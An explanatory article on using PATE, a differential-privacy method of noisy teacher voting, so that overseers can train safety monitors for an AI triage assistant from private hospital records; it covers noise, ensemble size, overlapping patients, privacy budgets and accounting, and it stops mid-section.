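# Noisy teacher voting and the oversight of AI with private data

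## Why oversight needs private records, and what differential privacy promises

Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) is a method for training a machine-learning model on sensitive data without exposing the data. The data's owner splits it into separate shares and trains one model, called a teacher, on each. The teachers then vote on how to label examples that are not sensitive, a program adds random noise to the vote counts, and only the winning label comes out. A final model, the student, learns from those labels, and only the student is released. *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method to protect the people whose records are used in training. The method may also help people check whether an AI system is safe when the evidence is in records they aren't allowed to read. But the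 noise makes some of the labels wrong, which can cause a safety check to miss a danger.

Suppose that 250 hospitals use the same AI triage assistant, a program that asks patients about their symptoms and tells them how urgently they need care. The hospitals' records show what the assistant advised and what happened to each patient, so they include the cases where the advice was unsafe. An overseer, such as a regulator or the assistant's developer, has to judge whether the assistant is safe but is not allowed to read the records. The hospitals are the data holders. An aggregator sits between them and the overseer. It is the party or program that counts the teachers' votes, adds the noise and returns a label. An auditor checks whether the overseer's tools work and are as private as the overseer claims.

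Although the hospitals are imaginary, unsafe triage advice is a real problem. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 vignettes written by clinicians, each under 16 conditions. The tool under-triaged 52% of the true emergencies, including diabetic ketoacidosis, advising less urgent care than the patient needed.

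A test like that requires no private data, but the overseer still needs patient records, partly because real cases are messier than vignettes. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies of AI-assisted and remote triage and found little validation outside the settings where developers had built the models. They want prospective validation across many centres, and checks on how the models treat different groups of patients, before hospitals use the models routinely. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices once they are in use. Records can also reveal errors that are hard to find otherwise. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) reports on 20 language models and four clinical search tools that gave advice on consultation cases. Following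 the advice could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. An omission is hard to spot in a transcript. It often becomes apparent only when the patient returns with the condition the assistant failed to mention, and the hospital's files include that visit.

Chatbot providers face a similar problem. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argues that some serious risks show up only across several interactions, but many business customers cannot let a provider keep their content. Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) that Anthropic had imposed a 30-day retention rule on business customers of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic has since moved to soften the rule.

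### Three tasks for an overseer

Oversight covers several jobs that require very different things from the records. The overseer may want to train a monitor, a model that reads the assistant's conversations and flags advice that looks unsafe. Or the overseer may want to estimate a failure rate, such as how many of every 10,000 patients the assistant wrongly told to wait. Or the overseer may want to find the conversation that led to a single incident, perhaps a death.

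PATE is a tool for training monitors. Overseers can estimate a failure rate without teachers, by adding noise to a count. None of the methods discussed here is suited to finding a single incident, because differential privacy prevents an output from visibly depending on any one record.

The hospitals can't safely provide data for the monitor by removing names and addresses from their records and sharing the rest, or by training a monitor on the full records and sharing only the model. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025) note in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* that attackers can re-identify anonymised records by linking them to other data. A trained model can also reveal its training data. Papernot and colleagues cite an attack that recovered individual faces from an image classifier by querying it repeatedly. In *SoK*, a survey of privacy technologies, Oualha (2025) adds that models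 tend to memorise rare cases, which makes minorities easy targets. Cases of unsafe advice are hopefully rare, so the monitor may tend to memorise them too.

### The definition

Differential privacy puts a number on what an output can give away about any one person. It starts from a pair of datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one individual's data. Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith (2011), in *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis*, call such datasets neighbours. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

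Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Suppose D contains a certain patient's record, and D′ is the same dataset with something irrelevant in that record's place. The overseer would be almost as likely to receive any given output from the hospitals with D′ as with D. The allowed ratio between the two likelihoods grows exponentially with ε.

A useful way to read the number is to imagine an attacker who sees the output and tries to tell whether a particular record was in the data. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal state the definition equivalently as a limit on how low the attacker's rates of false alarms and missed detections can both be. If δ is zero and the attacker accepts false alarms 5% of the time, the limits are as follows.

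| ε | e^ε | Highest possible chance of detecting a record that is there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 13.6% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

Blind guessing would succeed 5% of the time, so the attacker gains very little at ε = 0.1. At ε = 8, the guarantee alone rules out almost nothing. These are upper bounds, and a real attack may succeed far less often. Values near 8 do occur in practice. Papernot and colleagues report a total ε of 8.19 on one of their two image benchmarks and 2.04 on the other. A value of 2.04 limits the same attacker to about 38%.

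The δ allows for outright failure, and it has to be tiny. A procedure that published each record in full with probability δ, and otherwise released nothing, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0. If the hospitals hold five million records between them and δ = 10⁻⁵, that procedure would publish about fifty.

Two properties make the definition practical. The first is composition, which means that privacy losses add up over answers. Nissim and colleagues state that t answers, each of them (ε, δ)-differentially private, are together (tε, tδ)-differentially private, even if the overseer picks each question after seeing the previous answers. A hundred answers at ε = 0.1 therefore have a total ε of at most 10, although a tighter analysis can often lower that bound. The hospitals would set a limit on the total ε, called a privacy budget, and the teachers must stop answering once the overseer reaches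 it.

The other property, post-processing, is that later computation on the output adds no privacy loss, as long as it does not use the records again. If g is a computation on the output of M, then g(M(D)) lands in a set T exactly when M(D) lands in the set of outputs that g sends to T, and the definition already covers that set. So the overseer can train a student on the labels, run it on a million conversations, and publish its weights or give it to the auditor without increasing the hospitals' privacy loss.

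The noise added for differential privacy can have little effect on an estimated failure rate. Adding or removing one record changes a count by one, so noise with a standard deviation of about 14 is enough for ε = 0.1. Ashour and El-Banna project from scenario modelling that AI-assisted triage could mean 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 emergency visits. In one hospital with 10,000 visits, the noise could hide a difference of that size. Across 250 such hospitals, the difference would be 3,000 to 9,500 cases, while the noise would still have a standard deviation of about 14.

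### Whose privacy?

That calculation covers one record, but a patient may have many. An ε means little without the unit of privacy, which is the chosen definition of "one individual's data". The US standards body NIST, in its glossary entry *event-level privacy*, describes the narrowest choice, in which neighbouring databases differ in one event, such as a single transaction or row. In the example, an event would be one visit. Removing a patient with ten visits then takes ten steps, and the bound is multiplied by e^ε at each step. At ε = 1, the bound for the patient as a whole is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, instead of 2.72. If the unit is the patient, neighbouring databases differ in all the data about one patient, so the factor e^ε applies only once.

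The unit can also be a whole hospital. A hospital may want this protection, since a regulator who learns that St Mary's has a bad record has harmed St Mary's even without identifying any patient. For a simple count, though, protecting whole hospitals requires too much noise. One hospital with 10,000 visits could in principle shift the total by 10,000, so the noise has to grow by the same factor, to about 141,000 cases, which hides the 3,000 to 9,500 cases the overseer was looking for.

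PATE behaves differently, which is one of the better reasons to consider it for hospitals. Papernot and colleagues define neighbours as datasets that differ in one training example, but their analysis pessimistically assumes that changing one example may arbitrarily alter the teacher trained on it. That teacher still has only one vote, so the same ε covers a change to all of its training data. If each hospital trains one teacher, the ε quoted for a single record also holds for all of the hospital's records. Hamm, Cao and Belkin (2016) make this explicit in *Learning Privately from Multiparty Data* for their closely related method, which protects all of a party's samples and not just one.

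*Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (2025) describes PATE as requiring each user's data to sit in a single share. A company with one central database can arrange this, but hospitals that are not allowed to compare patient lists cannot easily do so. A patient known to two hospitals can then influence two teachers, so an advertised ε of 1 becomes 2 for that patient. The guarantee is weakest for people who use many hospitals, who are presumably often the sickest.

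### What stays exposed

Differential privacy limits what an output reveals about a unit. It has to leave facts about groups visible, because the analysis is meant to find them. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, the slides in which Near, Darais and colleagues set out NIST's approach, includes useful information about the population in its definition of a privacy-preserving analysis. Suppose the monitor learns that the assistant tends to play down chest pain in young women. Anyone who knows that a particular young woman asked it about chest pain can now guess that she got poor advice, and the guess is equally good whether or not her record was in the hospitals' data. If the unit is the patient, a hospital's failure rate is also a fact about a group, and an overseer could publish it without breaking the guarantee.

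The example submitted for labelling is also unprotected, because the guarantee covers only the records that the teachers learned from. If the overseer sends the teachers a real patient's conversation and asks whether the advice in it was safe, the guarantee does not hide that conversation from whoever runs the teachers. Papernot and colleagues therefore require the student's unlabelled examples, the public pool, to be public or at least not sensitive. They consider this a light requirement and point out that public medical datasets exist. It may be harder to meet for triage, because the overseer needs conversations with this particular assistant, and the realistic ones come from patients.

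Someone must also count the votes, and the basic definition of differential privacy applies to what that aggregator releases. An aggregator that keeps the raw votes has more information than the overseer receives.

### Where PATE comes from

If the hospitals in the example used PATE, each would train a teacher on its own records to tell safe advice from unsafe, without sharing those records. The overseer would assemble a public pool of conversations, perhaps ones that clinicians have acted out with the assistant, and submit them to the teachers one at a time. For each conversation, all 250 teachers vote "safe" or "unsafe", the aggregator adds noise to the two counts, and the overseer receives the label with the higher noisy count. Each label uses up some of the privacy budget. When there are enough labels or the budget has run out, the overseer trains a student on the labels and uses it as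 the monitor.

The scheme took about ten years to reach this form. Nissim and colleagues first presented their "sample and aggregate" method in 2007 as a way to publish the results of computations too complicated to analyse for privacy case by case. The method runs the computation on several small random samples of the database and combines the results. One person's data is unlikely to fall into any given sample, so it can seldom change the combined answer much.

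In *Multiparty Differential Privacy via Aggregation of Locally Trained Classifiers*, Pathak, Rane and Raj (2010) treated the samples as belonging to different owners. Each party trains a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on its own data. A cryptographic protocol then averages the classifiers' weights and adds noise without revealing any party's classifier to the others. Because averaging works only on numerical weights, the method can't combine decision trees or classifiers of different types.

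Hamm and colleagues avoided that problem by having the local classifiers label a set of auxiliary data and training one global classifier on the result. With plain majority voting, one party can flip every label by itself if the other parties are tied on every example, and the noise has to be large enough to cover that worst case, however unlikely it is. They instead trained on the fraction of votes for each label, which one party can shift only slightly, and added noise to the finished classifier. Their proof holds only for a restricted class of models, in effect logistic regression. Papernot and colleagues added the noise to the votes instead, released only the top label for each example and limited how many labels the student could request. This let both the teachers and the student be any kind of model, including deep neural networks.

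All of this work is about the privacy of training data. The follow-up paper *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* gives the same purpose, with medical records as its leading example, and so does the review *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025). Using PATE to oversee an AI system would extend this work, and there appears to be no published case of it. The privacy proof applies without change. Papernot and colleagues say that their techniques also work when the data are already divided for regulatory or competitive reasons, as the hospitals' data are. Accuracy is less certain, because their main experiments divided up single benchmark datasets, and 250 hospitals with different patients and record-keeping habits may disagree far more than 250 slices of one dataset.

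The nearest thing to a precedent is work by Hamm and colleagues, who tested their method on detecting network intrusions and malicious web addresses. They also suggest that computer users could build a malware detector together without sharing their usage data. Such detectors are a kind of monitor trained on private evidence of harm, but they analyze network traffic and web links rather than an AI system's advice.

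## Splitting the records among teachers and adding noise to their votes

Each of the 250 hospitals' teachers is trained on its own share of the records, without any privacy protection. A teacher may well memorise some of its patients' records, so Papernot and colleagues never release the teachers.

When the overseer submits a conversation x from the public pool, the aggregator counts n_j(x), the number of teachers that chose label j, for each label. The overseer receives one label per conversation, so *Private Multi-Winner Voting for Machine Learning* (2022) classes PATE as a single-label method. An overseer who wanted to know both whether the advice understated the urgency and whether it left out a warning could hold two votes, but each answer would add to the privacy loss.

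Releasing the winning label without noise can reveal a single hospital's vote. Suppose 125 hospitals vote "safe", 124 vote "unsafe", and only St Mary's has yet to vote. If the aggregator resolves ties as "unsafe", the label will match St Mary's vote, which may depend on a single patient's record. Adding random noise to the counts hides that vote. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 40 on each count, the label comes out "safe" 51.4% of the time if St Mary's votes "safe" and 50% of the time if it votes "unsafe", so an observer learns almost nothing about the hospital from the label.

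Papernot and colleagues used Laplace noise:

label = argmax_j { n_j(x) + Lap(1/γ) }.

Here argmax_j means "the label j with the highest value", and Lap(1/γ) is a fresh random number for each count. Its probability density peaks at zero and falls by a factor of e with every step of 1/γ away from zero. A smaller γ means more noise and stronger privacy. (The paper has this the wrong way round in one sentence, though its theorems are right.)

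If one teacher changes its vote, one count falls by one and another rises by one. Each shift changes the likelihood of any noisy count by a factor of at most e^γ, so the probability of any label changes by a factor of at most e^(2γ), and the label is (2γ, 0)-differentially private. Papernot and colleagues set the noise scale 1/γ to 20 and report ε = 0.05 per label, but their theorem gives 0.1. A check on a 230-to-20 vote supports the larger figure, because moving one vote to the losing side raises that side's chance of winning by 9.6%, while ε = 0.05 would allow at most 5.1%.

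*Scalable Private Learning with PATE* replaced the Laplace noise with Gaussian noise, a rule its authors call GNMax:

label = argmax_j { n_j(x) + N(0, σ²) },

where N(0, σ²) is a draw from the normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

### How often the noise changes the winner

Suppose label A leads label B by a gap g. The aggregator adds Z_A to the first count and Z_B to the second, both independent draws from N(0, σ²). Label B wins if Z_B − Z_A is larger than g. The difference between two independent normal variables is itself normal, and their variances add, so Z_B − Z_A has mean zero and standard deviation √2 σ. The probability that the noise flips the label is therefore

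1 − Φ(g / (√2 σ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With more than two labels, adding up this quantity over all of the leader's rivals gives an upper bound.

The table applies the formula to 250 teachers with σ = 40, a value that *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* used with ensembles of this size. The last column is for Laplace noise with the same standard deviation, for which Papernot and colleagues derived a flip probability of (2 + γg) / (4e^(γg)).

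| Votes | Gap | Flips with Gaussian noise | Flips with Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 to 0 | 250 | 0.0005% | 0.04% |
| 230 to 20 | 210 | 0.01% | 0.14% |
| 150 to 100 | 50 | 19% | 16% |
| 130 to 120 | 10 | 43% | 41% |

When nearly all the hospitals agree, the overseer can treat the noisy label as the true result of the vote. When they split 150 to 100, the noise reverses about one label in five. At 130 to 120, the label is not much better than a coin toss. Tran and Fioretto (2023), in *On the Fairness Impacts of Private Ensembles Models*, point to the extreme case in which one label leads by only two votes. With 250 teachers, that is a split of 126 to 124, and the noise reverses 48.6% of such labels.

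Flipping a label can also correct it, which happens 43% of the time when 130 hospitals mistakenly vote "safe". The formula measures how reliably the aggregator reports the vote, but the accuracy of the labels also depends on how often the majority is right.

### Why the shape of the noise matters

The two kinds of noise in the table differ mainly in how often they produce very large values. Gaussian noise does so less often, which helps when the vote is lopsided, because only an unusually large draw can overturn a big lead. In close votes, moderate draws can change the result, and Gaussian noise does slightly worse.

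Thin tails matter more when there are many labels, because each losing label gets its own noise draw and any one of them might be large enough to change the winner. Suppose 250 teachers choose among 150 labels, 200 of them agree, and the other 50 votes go to 50 different labels. With a standard deviation of 40, Laplace noise gives the wrong winner about 12% of the time and Gaussian noise less than 2%. With a single rival label and the same lead, the figures would be about 0.2% and 0.02%.

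That comparison holds the standard deviation fixed, but an overseer needs to know which noise gives better labels for the same privacy loss. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* tested this on Glyph, a set of computer-font images of 150 symbols. With 1,000 teachers, Gaussian noise had a lower privacy loss than Laplace noise at every level of label accuracy. The paper explains the advantage with a rough calculation in which a lead of 4σ has a flip probability of about 10⁻⁷. The paper's exact formula gives 0.23%, so the benefit is real but smaller than the rough calculation suggests.

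The advantage nearly disappears with fewer labels. *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* reused the votes of Papernot and colleagues' 250 teachers on two sets of digit images and compared a family of noise shapes at matched privacy levels. Laplace and Gaussian noise were almost equally accurate with ten possible labels. In simulated votes, Gaussian noise was close to the best of the family whenever the label with the most votes was correct. The hospitals have only two labels, so they could probably use either.

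The privacy guarantee doesn't depend on the number of labels, since one teacher can still change only two vote counts. An overseer could replace "unsafe" with five specific kinds of unsafe advice without weakening the guarantee. But hospitals that agree that a conversation is unsafe might disagree about the kind, which would shrink the gap between the top two counts.

### How many teachers

The flip probability depends on the gap in votes, so a larger ensemble can tolerate more noise. If 60% of teachers favour one label and σ is 40, an ensemble of 50 has a gap of 10 and flips 43% of the time. An ensemble of 250 flips 19% of the time, and one of 1,000 flips 0.02% of the time. Tran and Fioretto prove the corresponding result for a unanimous vote, where the gap equals the number of teachers. By their formula, 50 unanimous teachers are no more reliable than 250 who split 150 to 100.

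Adding teachers leaves each one with fewer records to learn from, so their number can't grow indefinitely. Papernot and colleagues looked for a workable number by training ensembles of 10, 100 and 250 teachers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and SVHN, photographs of house numbers from Google Street View. With 250 teachers, each MNIST teacher had only 240 training images. The table shows the results for 250 teachers with a noise scale of 20, the setting for which they report ε = 0.05 per label.

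| Dataset | One model trained on all the data | Average single teacher | Noisy label from 250 teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.18% | 83.86% | 93.18% |
| SVHN | 92.80% | 83.18% | 87.79% |

On both datasets, the noisy vote is more accurate than the average teacher. Teachers trained on different images make different mistakes, many of which cancel out. Noise probably caused few of the remaining errors. The average gap between the top two digits stayed above 60% of the ensemble, or 150 votes, and at this noise scale any one rival digit has a 0.13% chance of overcoming a 150-vote lead. So most of the wrong labels must come from images that split the teachers or misled most of them.

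*Scalable Private Learning with PATE* tested ensembles of 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 teachers on Glyph, which has about 65 million training images. Each teacher's share fell from 650,000 images in the smallest ensemble to 13,000 in the largest. The larger ensembles gave a better trade-off between label accuracy and privacy, because the researchers could add more noise without changing many of the winning labels. Even the smallest share was about 50 times the size of an MNIST teacher's, so the result shows that 5,000 teachers can work when data are plentiful but is little evidence for how they would do when data are scarce. Tran and Fioretto found that larger ensembles reduced flips and raised accuracy on a credit-card dataset, but they warn that accuracy can fall once the shares get too small.

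Some later methods avoid splitting the records. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) describes one that replaces teachers trained on separate shares with nearest neighbours, the stored examples most similar to the one in question. A chatbot provider with one central database might prefer this method. The hospitals' records are already split, however, and the number of hospitals is fixed.

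### One teacher per hospital

Hospitals differ far more than slices of one benchmark dataset do, and even their records come in different forms. *Improving data sharing between acute hospitals in England* found that, of 152 hospital trusts (the public bodies that run England's hospitals), 23% still used paper records and the rest used systems from 21 different vendors. PATE can handle these different formats because each hospital can build its teacher in its own way, as long as the teacher can label the overseer's conversations. A hospital with paper records would have to digitise them first.

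The variety of patients is harder to deal with. *Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2024), a review of methods for learning from data held in several places, says that differences between data holders can make teachers' predictions highly inconsistent. Inconsistency shrinks the gap between the vote counts. If a 230–20 vote narrows to 150–100, the probability that noise changes the winner rises from 0.01% to 19%. The review describes a proposed remedy in which the teachers share an auxiliary global model that keeps them from diverging too much. That requires the hospitals to coordinate during training, which plain PATE doesn't.

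Hospitals can also be consistently wrong. Suppose only the 50 hospitals with specialist heart units have seen enough cases to recognise a certain kind of bad advice about chest pain. The vote is then 200 to 50 for "safe", and the noise overturns it only 0.4% of the time. Averaging removes mistakes that hospitals make independently, but not a mistake that 200 of them make for the same reason. Adding more hospitals of the same kind would only make the wrong answer more certain.

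Some evidence suggests that locally trained teachers can work on medical data. In *Decentralized Differentially Private Segmentation with PATE*, Fay, Sjölund and Oechtering (2020) adapted the method to outlining tumours in brain scans. Institutions train their teachers without communicating with each other. At the same level of privacy, their best variant matched the true outlines more closely than earlier work that repeatedly averaged noisy updates from all the institutions. But outlining a tumour is very different from judging advice, and hospitals probably differ less on what counts as a tumour than on what counts as safe advice.

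### Patients with records at several hospitals

Shares that follow hospital boundaries also overlap, because some patients have records at more than one hospital. A review of English health records, *Extent of Digital Health Fragmentation and Potential Implications for Antimicrobial Prescribing*, cites a study of patients who went to hospital more than once within 12 months. Between 2013 and 2015, 26% of them attended more than one trust.

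With Laplace noise, the worst-case cost of one label triples for a patient with records at three hospitals, from ε = 0.1 to 0.3 at a noise scale of 20. For Gaussian noise, Mühl, Rinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Individualized PATE*, work out the cost in terms of Rényi differential privacy, a variant of the definition in which the costs of successive labels simply add up. If u teachers have learned from a record, one label costs it at most

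u² · α / σ²,

where α is a parameter of the accounting method. The cost grows with the square of u because u teachers can move a count by u votes, and the cost of Gaussian noise depends on the square of the largest possible shift. So the patient at three hospitals pays nine times as much per label as a patient at one, as if the aggregator had used σ = 13.3 instead of 40. When the total over many labels is converted back to an ordinary ε, this worst-case bound comes out between three and nine times as large.

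The aggregator could restore the advertised protection for this patient by tripling σ to 120, but then the noise would reverse even a 230-to-20 vote 11% of the time, and a 150-to-100 vote 38% of the time. Alternatively, the hospitals could assign each patient to one hospital and leave out the patient's other records, but they would have to find out which patients they share, and they would lose evidence. If the assistant missed a condition and the patient went to a different hospital when it got worse, the records of the error and its consequences would be at different hospitals, and neither teacher would learn from both.

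The patients with the weakest protection may also have the most to lose from exposure. *Super fragmented* studied Americans with many hospital admissions in a year. Those who had used three or more hospitals were most often admitted for chronic illness, psychiatric disease or substance abuse. Many of them have diagnoses they would especially want to keep private, though they aren't clearly the sickest patients, since patients whose admissions were spread over more hospitals had lower in-hospital mortality.

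### Different budgets for different people

Some patients may be willing to accept less protection than others. Ordinary PATE has one privacy budget for everyone, so the teachers have to stop answering once they have used up what the most cautious patient allows. Mühl and colleagues propose two ways to use the larger budgets that other patients allow.

The first, upsampling, copies the records of less cautious people into several shares. Someone with three times the budget of the most cautious group might have a record in three shares, so the method deliberately uses the overlap between shares that is otherwise a problem. The second, weighting, keeps the shares as they are but counts some teachers' votes more heavily. A teacher with weight w causes its patients w² times as much privacy loss per label, so doubling a hospital's weight quadruples that loss.

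The researchers tested upsampling and weighting on MNIST with privacy budgets of ε = 1 for 34% of the records, ε = 2 for 43% and ε = 3 for 23%. Standard PATE produced 365 labels before the strictest budget ran out. Upsampling produced 1,333 and weighting 1,312, and about 97% of the labels were correct in all three cases. On SVHN, the number of labels rose from 90 to about 400, again with no real loss of accuracy.

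Only weighting is practical for hospitals, because upsampling would require sending records from one hospital to another. But a hospital's weight must satisfy the strictest budget among all the patients its teacher learned from, and a hospital with thousands of patients will almost certainly have some cautious ones. It could train separate teachers for cautious and relaxed patients, but each teacher would then learn from fewer records. Mühl and colleagues doubt that patients should choose a value of ε themselves. They suggest offering patients options such as "high", "average" or "low" protection and letting a regulator or an ethics committee set the values.

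Unequal budgets can also bias the result. On a census dataset used to predict who earns more than $50,000, the researchers raised the budget of the high earners, who are the minority, from about 0.69 to 2.77. The student's accuracy on high earners rose from 25% to 84%, while its accuracy on everyone else fell from 98% to 74%. If patients whom the triage assistant had harmed asked for more privacy than the rest, their smaller budgets could mean that their records influence the monitor least, even though those cases matter most.

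One person's choice of privacy budget may also affect another's risk. *Your Privacy Depends on Others* (2026) shows this for methods that sample people's data at rates set by their budgets. A person's actual exposure then depends on what everyone else chose, and colluding participants can pick budgets that make a target easier to attack without breaking anyone's formal guarantee. Weighting doesn't sample records, so the attack doesn't apply directly. But Mühl and colleagues scale the weights to a fixed total, so one hospital's weight still depends on the other hospitals' budgets.

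### Hiding the votes and the question

In the designs described so far, the aggregator sees how each hospital voted, and the hospitals can read every conversation the overseer submits. *CaPC Learning* (Choquette-Choo, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) uses cryptography to prevent both. CaPC stands for "confidential and private collaborative" learning, and the paper's running example is also a network of hospitals. The participants take turns asking each other for labels, and each uses the answers to improve its own model. If the overseer asked for the labels instead, one query would go as follows.

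1. The overseer encrypts a conversation and sends it to every hospital. Each hospital runs its teacher on the encrypted text, using a form of encryption that allows computation without decryption, and gets an encrypted result that it can't read.
2. The overseer and the hospital turn that result into a vote, split into two random-looking parts. If the vote is (1, 0), meaning "safe", the overseer might get (17, −5) and the hospital (−16, 5). Neither part means anything without the other.
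3. Each hospital sends its part to a third party called the privacy guardian, who adds up all the parts and adds the noise. The overseer adds up the parts from its side.
4. The overseer and the guardian jointly compute which label has the highest noisy total. The overseer learns only that label, and the guardian learns nothing.

With this protocol, an overseer with lawful access to some real patients' conversations could have them labelled without showing them to 250 hospitals.

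The protocol assumes that all the parties follow the rules, even if they try to learn what they can, and that the guardian doesn't collude with anyone. If the guardian and the overseer pooled their parts, they could reconstruct every hospital's vote. A guardian who left out the noise would break the privacy guarantee. The protocol also doesn't stop a hospital from voting dishonestly, though one false vote has little effect. In a 150–100 split, one hospital switching sides would raise the flip probability by about one percentage point. If several hospitals collude to learn about the others, the conversations stay confidential, but ε grows in proportion to the number of colluders.

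Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested the protocol with 250 parties on SVHN and 50 on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Getting labels from the others raised a party's own accuracy by 1.92 percentage points on SVHN and 4.09 on CIFAR10. But the SVHN result used ε = 2, while the CIFAR10 result used ε = 20, at which the formal guarantee is practically meaningless. With only 50 voters, the researchers had to cut σ from 40 to 7 to keep the labels useful. In a separate SVHN test, the gain rose from 0.62 points with 150 parties to 3.87 with 400, even as ε fell from 3.50 to 1.91. Part of that rise occurred because each party had less data and so had more to learn from the others.

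In tests with small image classifiers, running a model on encrypted input took 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as running it normally. A teacher that can follow a conversation between a patient and an assistant would probably be much larger, and all 250 hospitals would have to do this extra computing for every label.

For groups of fewer than 50 organisations, Choquette-Choo and colleagues suggest that each split its own data and train several teachers, which they call virtual parties. The extra votes allow for more noise. If each patient's records stay within one share, the patient is as well protected as before. But a hospital that trains four teachers has four votes, so the hospital itself is only as well protected as a patient with records in four places.

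## Counting the privacy cost of each answer

Every label depends slightly on every hospital's records, and the noise hides that dependence only while there are few labels. In the earlier example where St Mary's cast the deciding vote, its choice moved the chance of a "safe" label only from 50% to 51.4%. But an overseer who submitted the same conversation 10,000 times could count the "safe" labels and guess St Mary's vote correctly more than nine times in ten. Refusing exact repeats wouldn't prevent this, because the overseer could change a word each time. The aggregator therefore has to count every label against the privacy budget.

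Adding up the ε of each label gives a total that is much too high, because it assumes that every label reveals as much as possible and that all of them point the same way. In practice, some noise draws make it look as if St Mary's voted "safe" and others as if it voted "unsafe", and much of this evidence cancels out.

### Adding up the labels

Rényi differential privacy takes account of that cancellation. Let P be the probabilities of the possible outputs on one dataset and Q the probabilities on a neighbouring one. The method measures how far apart they are by

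D_λ(P‖Q) = (1/(λ − 1)) · ln E_{x∼Q}[(P(x)/Q(x))^λ].

The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is how many times as likely output x is on the first dataset as on the second. The formula averages this ratio raised to the power λ, called the order, which can be any number above 1. The order is the α in the earlier formula for patients with records at several hospitals. A higher order gives more weight to the most revealing outputs.

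*Scalable Private Learning with PATE* derives the cost of a GNMax label from a known result for Gaussian noise, which is that a count that can move by one costs λ/(2σ²). A teacher that changes its vote moves two counts, so each label costs λ/σ². Costs at the same order add up, so k labels cost kλ/σ². Adding ln(1/δ)/(λ − 1) converts the sum to an ordinary ε:

ε = kλ/σ² + ln(1/δ)/(λ − 1).

Raising λ increases the first term and shrinks the second, so each k has a best order. It is λ = 1 + σ√(ln(1/δ)/k), which gives

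ε = k/σ² + 2√(k · ln(1/δ))/σ.

The table shows the totals for σ = 40 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Labels | Best order λ | Total ε, Rényi accounting | Total ε, Gaussian accounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.6 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.3 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.4 | 23 | 21 |

These totals hold however the hospitals vote. At first the square-root term dominates, so ten times as many labels multiply the total by a little over three. Even so, the guarantee is weak by 1,000 labels and practically meaningless by 10,000.

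The last column uses Gaussian differential privacy, which tracks the whole trade-off between an attacker's false alarms and missed detections instead of a single average. Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026), in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, chose it for their tests of GNMax because it adds up the privacy loss from Gaussian noise exactly. The improvement is useful but doesn't change the overall conclusion.

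The choice of δ also affects the total. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* recommends a δ smaller than one divided by the number of training records. For hospitals with five million records, that means a δ below 2 × 10⁻⁷, which raises the Rényi total for 1,000 labels from 6.0 to at least 6.8.

### Oversight that continues for years

Once the overseer has trained a monitor, running it uses no more of the budget. But the assistant will change, and if a new version gives a kind of bad advice that wasn't in the monitor's training data, the overseer will need new labels.

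Suppose the developer updates the assistant every three months and the overseer wants 1,000 labels for each version. After five years, the teachers have produced 20,000 labels, and the worst-case ε is about 36. If the hospitals instead limit ε for the whole five years, the overseer gets about 84 labels per version with a limit of 8 and six with a limit of 2.

Adding more noise would allow more queries under the same privacy guarantee, but with 250 teachers the vote soon becomes unreliable. Producing 20,000 labels within ε = 2 would require a σ of about 500, and that much noise reverses even a unanimous vote 36% of the time. Zhu and colleagues found the same problem in experiments on six datasets of census, marketing, image and text data. When they increased the number of queries under a fixed total guarantee, GNMax's accuracy fell towards random guessing on all six, even though they let it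 use the best number of teachers without counting that choice against the guarantee. They point out that people usually use PATE to label a modest set of examples for a student, not to answer queries indefinitely. An overseer who returns with new queries at every update gradually moves towards indefinite use.

A larger ensemble would help, because with 5,000 unanimous teachers, noise of σ = 500 would almost never change the winner. A chatbot provider with millions of users might be able to train that many teachers, but the number of hospitals is fixed.

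The hospitals could also use fresh records. A record loses privacy only through labels from teachers trained on it. If the hospitals trained new teachers for each version of the assistant, using only visits that involved that version, each visit would affect 1,000 labels and its ε would stay at 6.0. These records are also the most relevant, but each teacher would have only three months of data, with few cases of unsafe advice. The overseer would also have to wait for the records to accumulate while patients were already using the new version.

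Fresh records don't help everyone equally. A patient who visits every quarter contributes to every set of teachers, so that patient's ε still rises to 36 over five years. The same is true of each hospital, if the guarantee is meant to protect hospitals.

The overseer also needs to keep part of the privacy budget in reserve. If routine checks use up the whole budget, none will be left for investigating an update that turns out to be dangerous.

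### Lower costs when the teachers agree

The worst-case calculation assigns the same privacy loss to a unanimous vote as to a tie. That seems too high for a unanimous vote, because no single hospital could realistically have changed a 250-to-0 result. Papernot and colleagues therefore used a data-dependent analysis, which calculates the privacy loss for each label from the actual votes.

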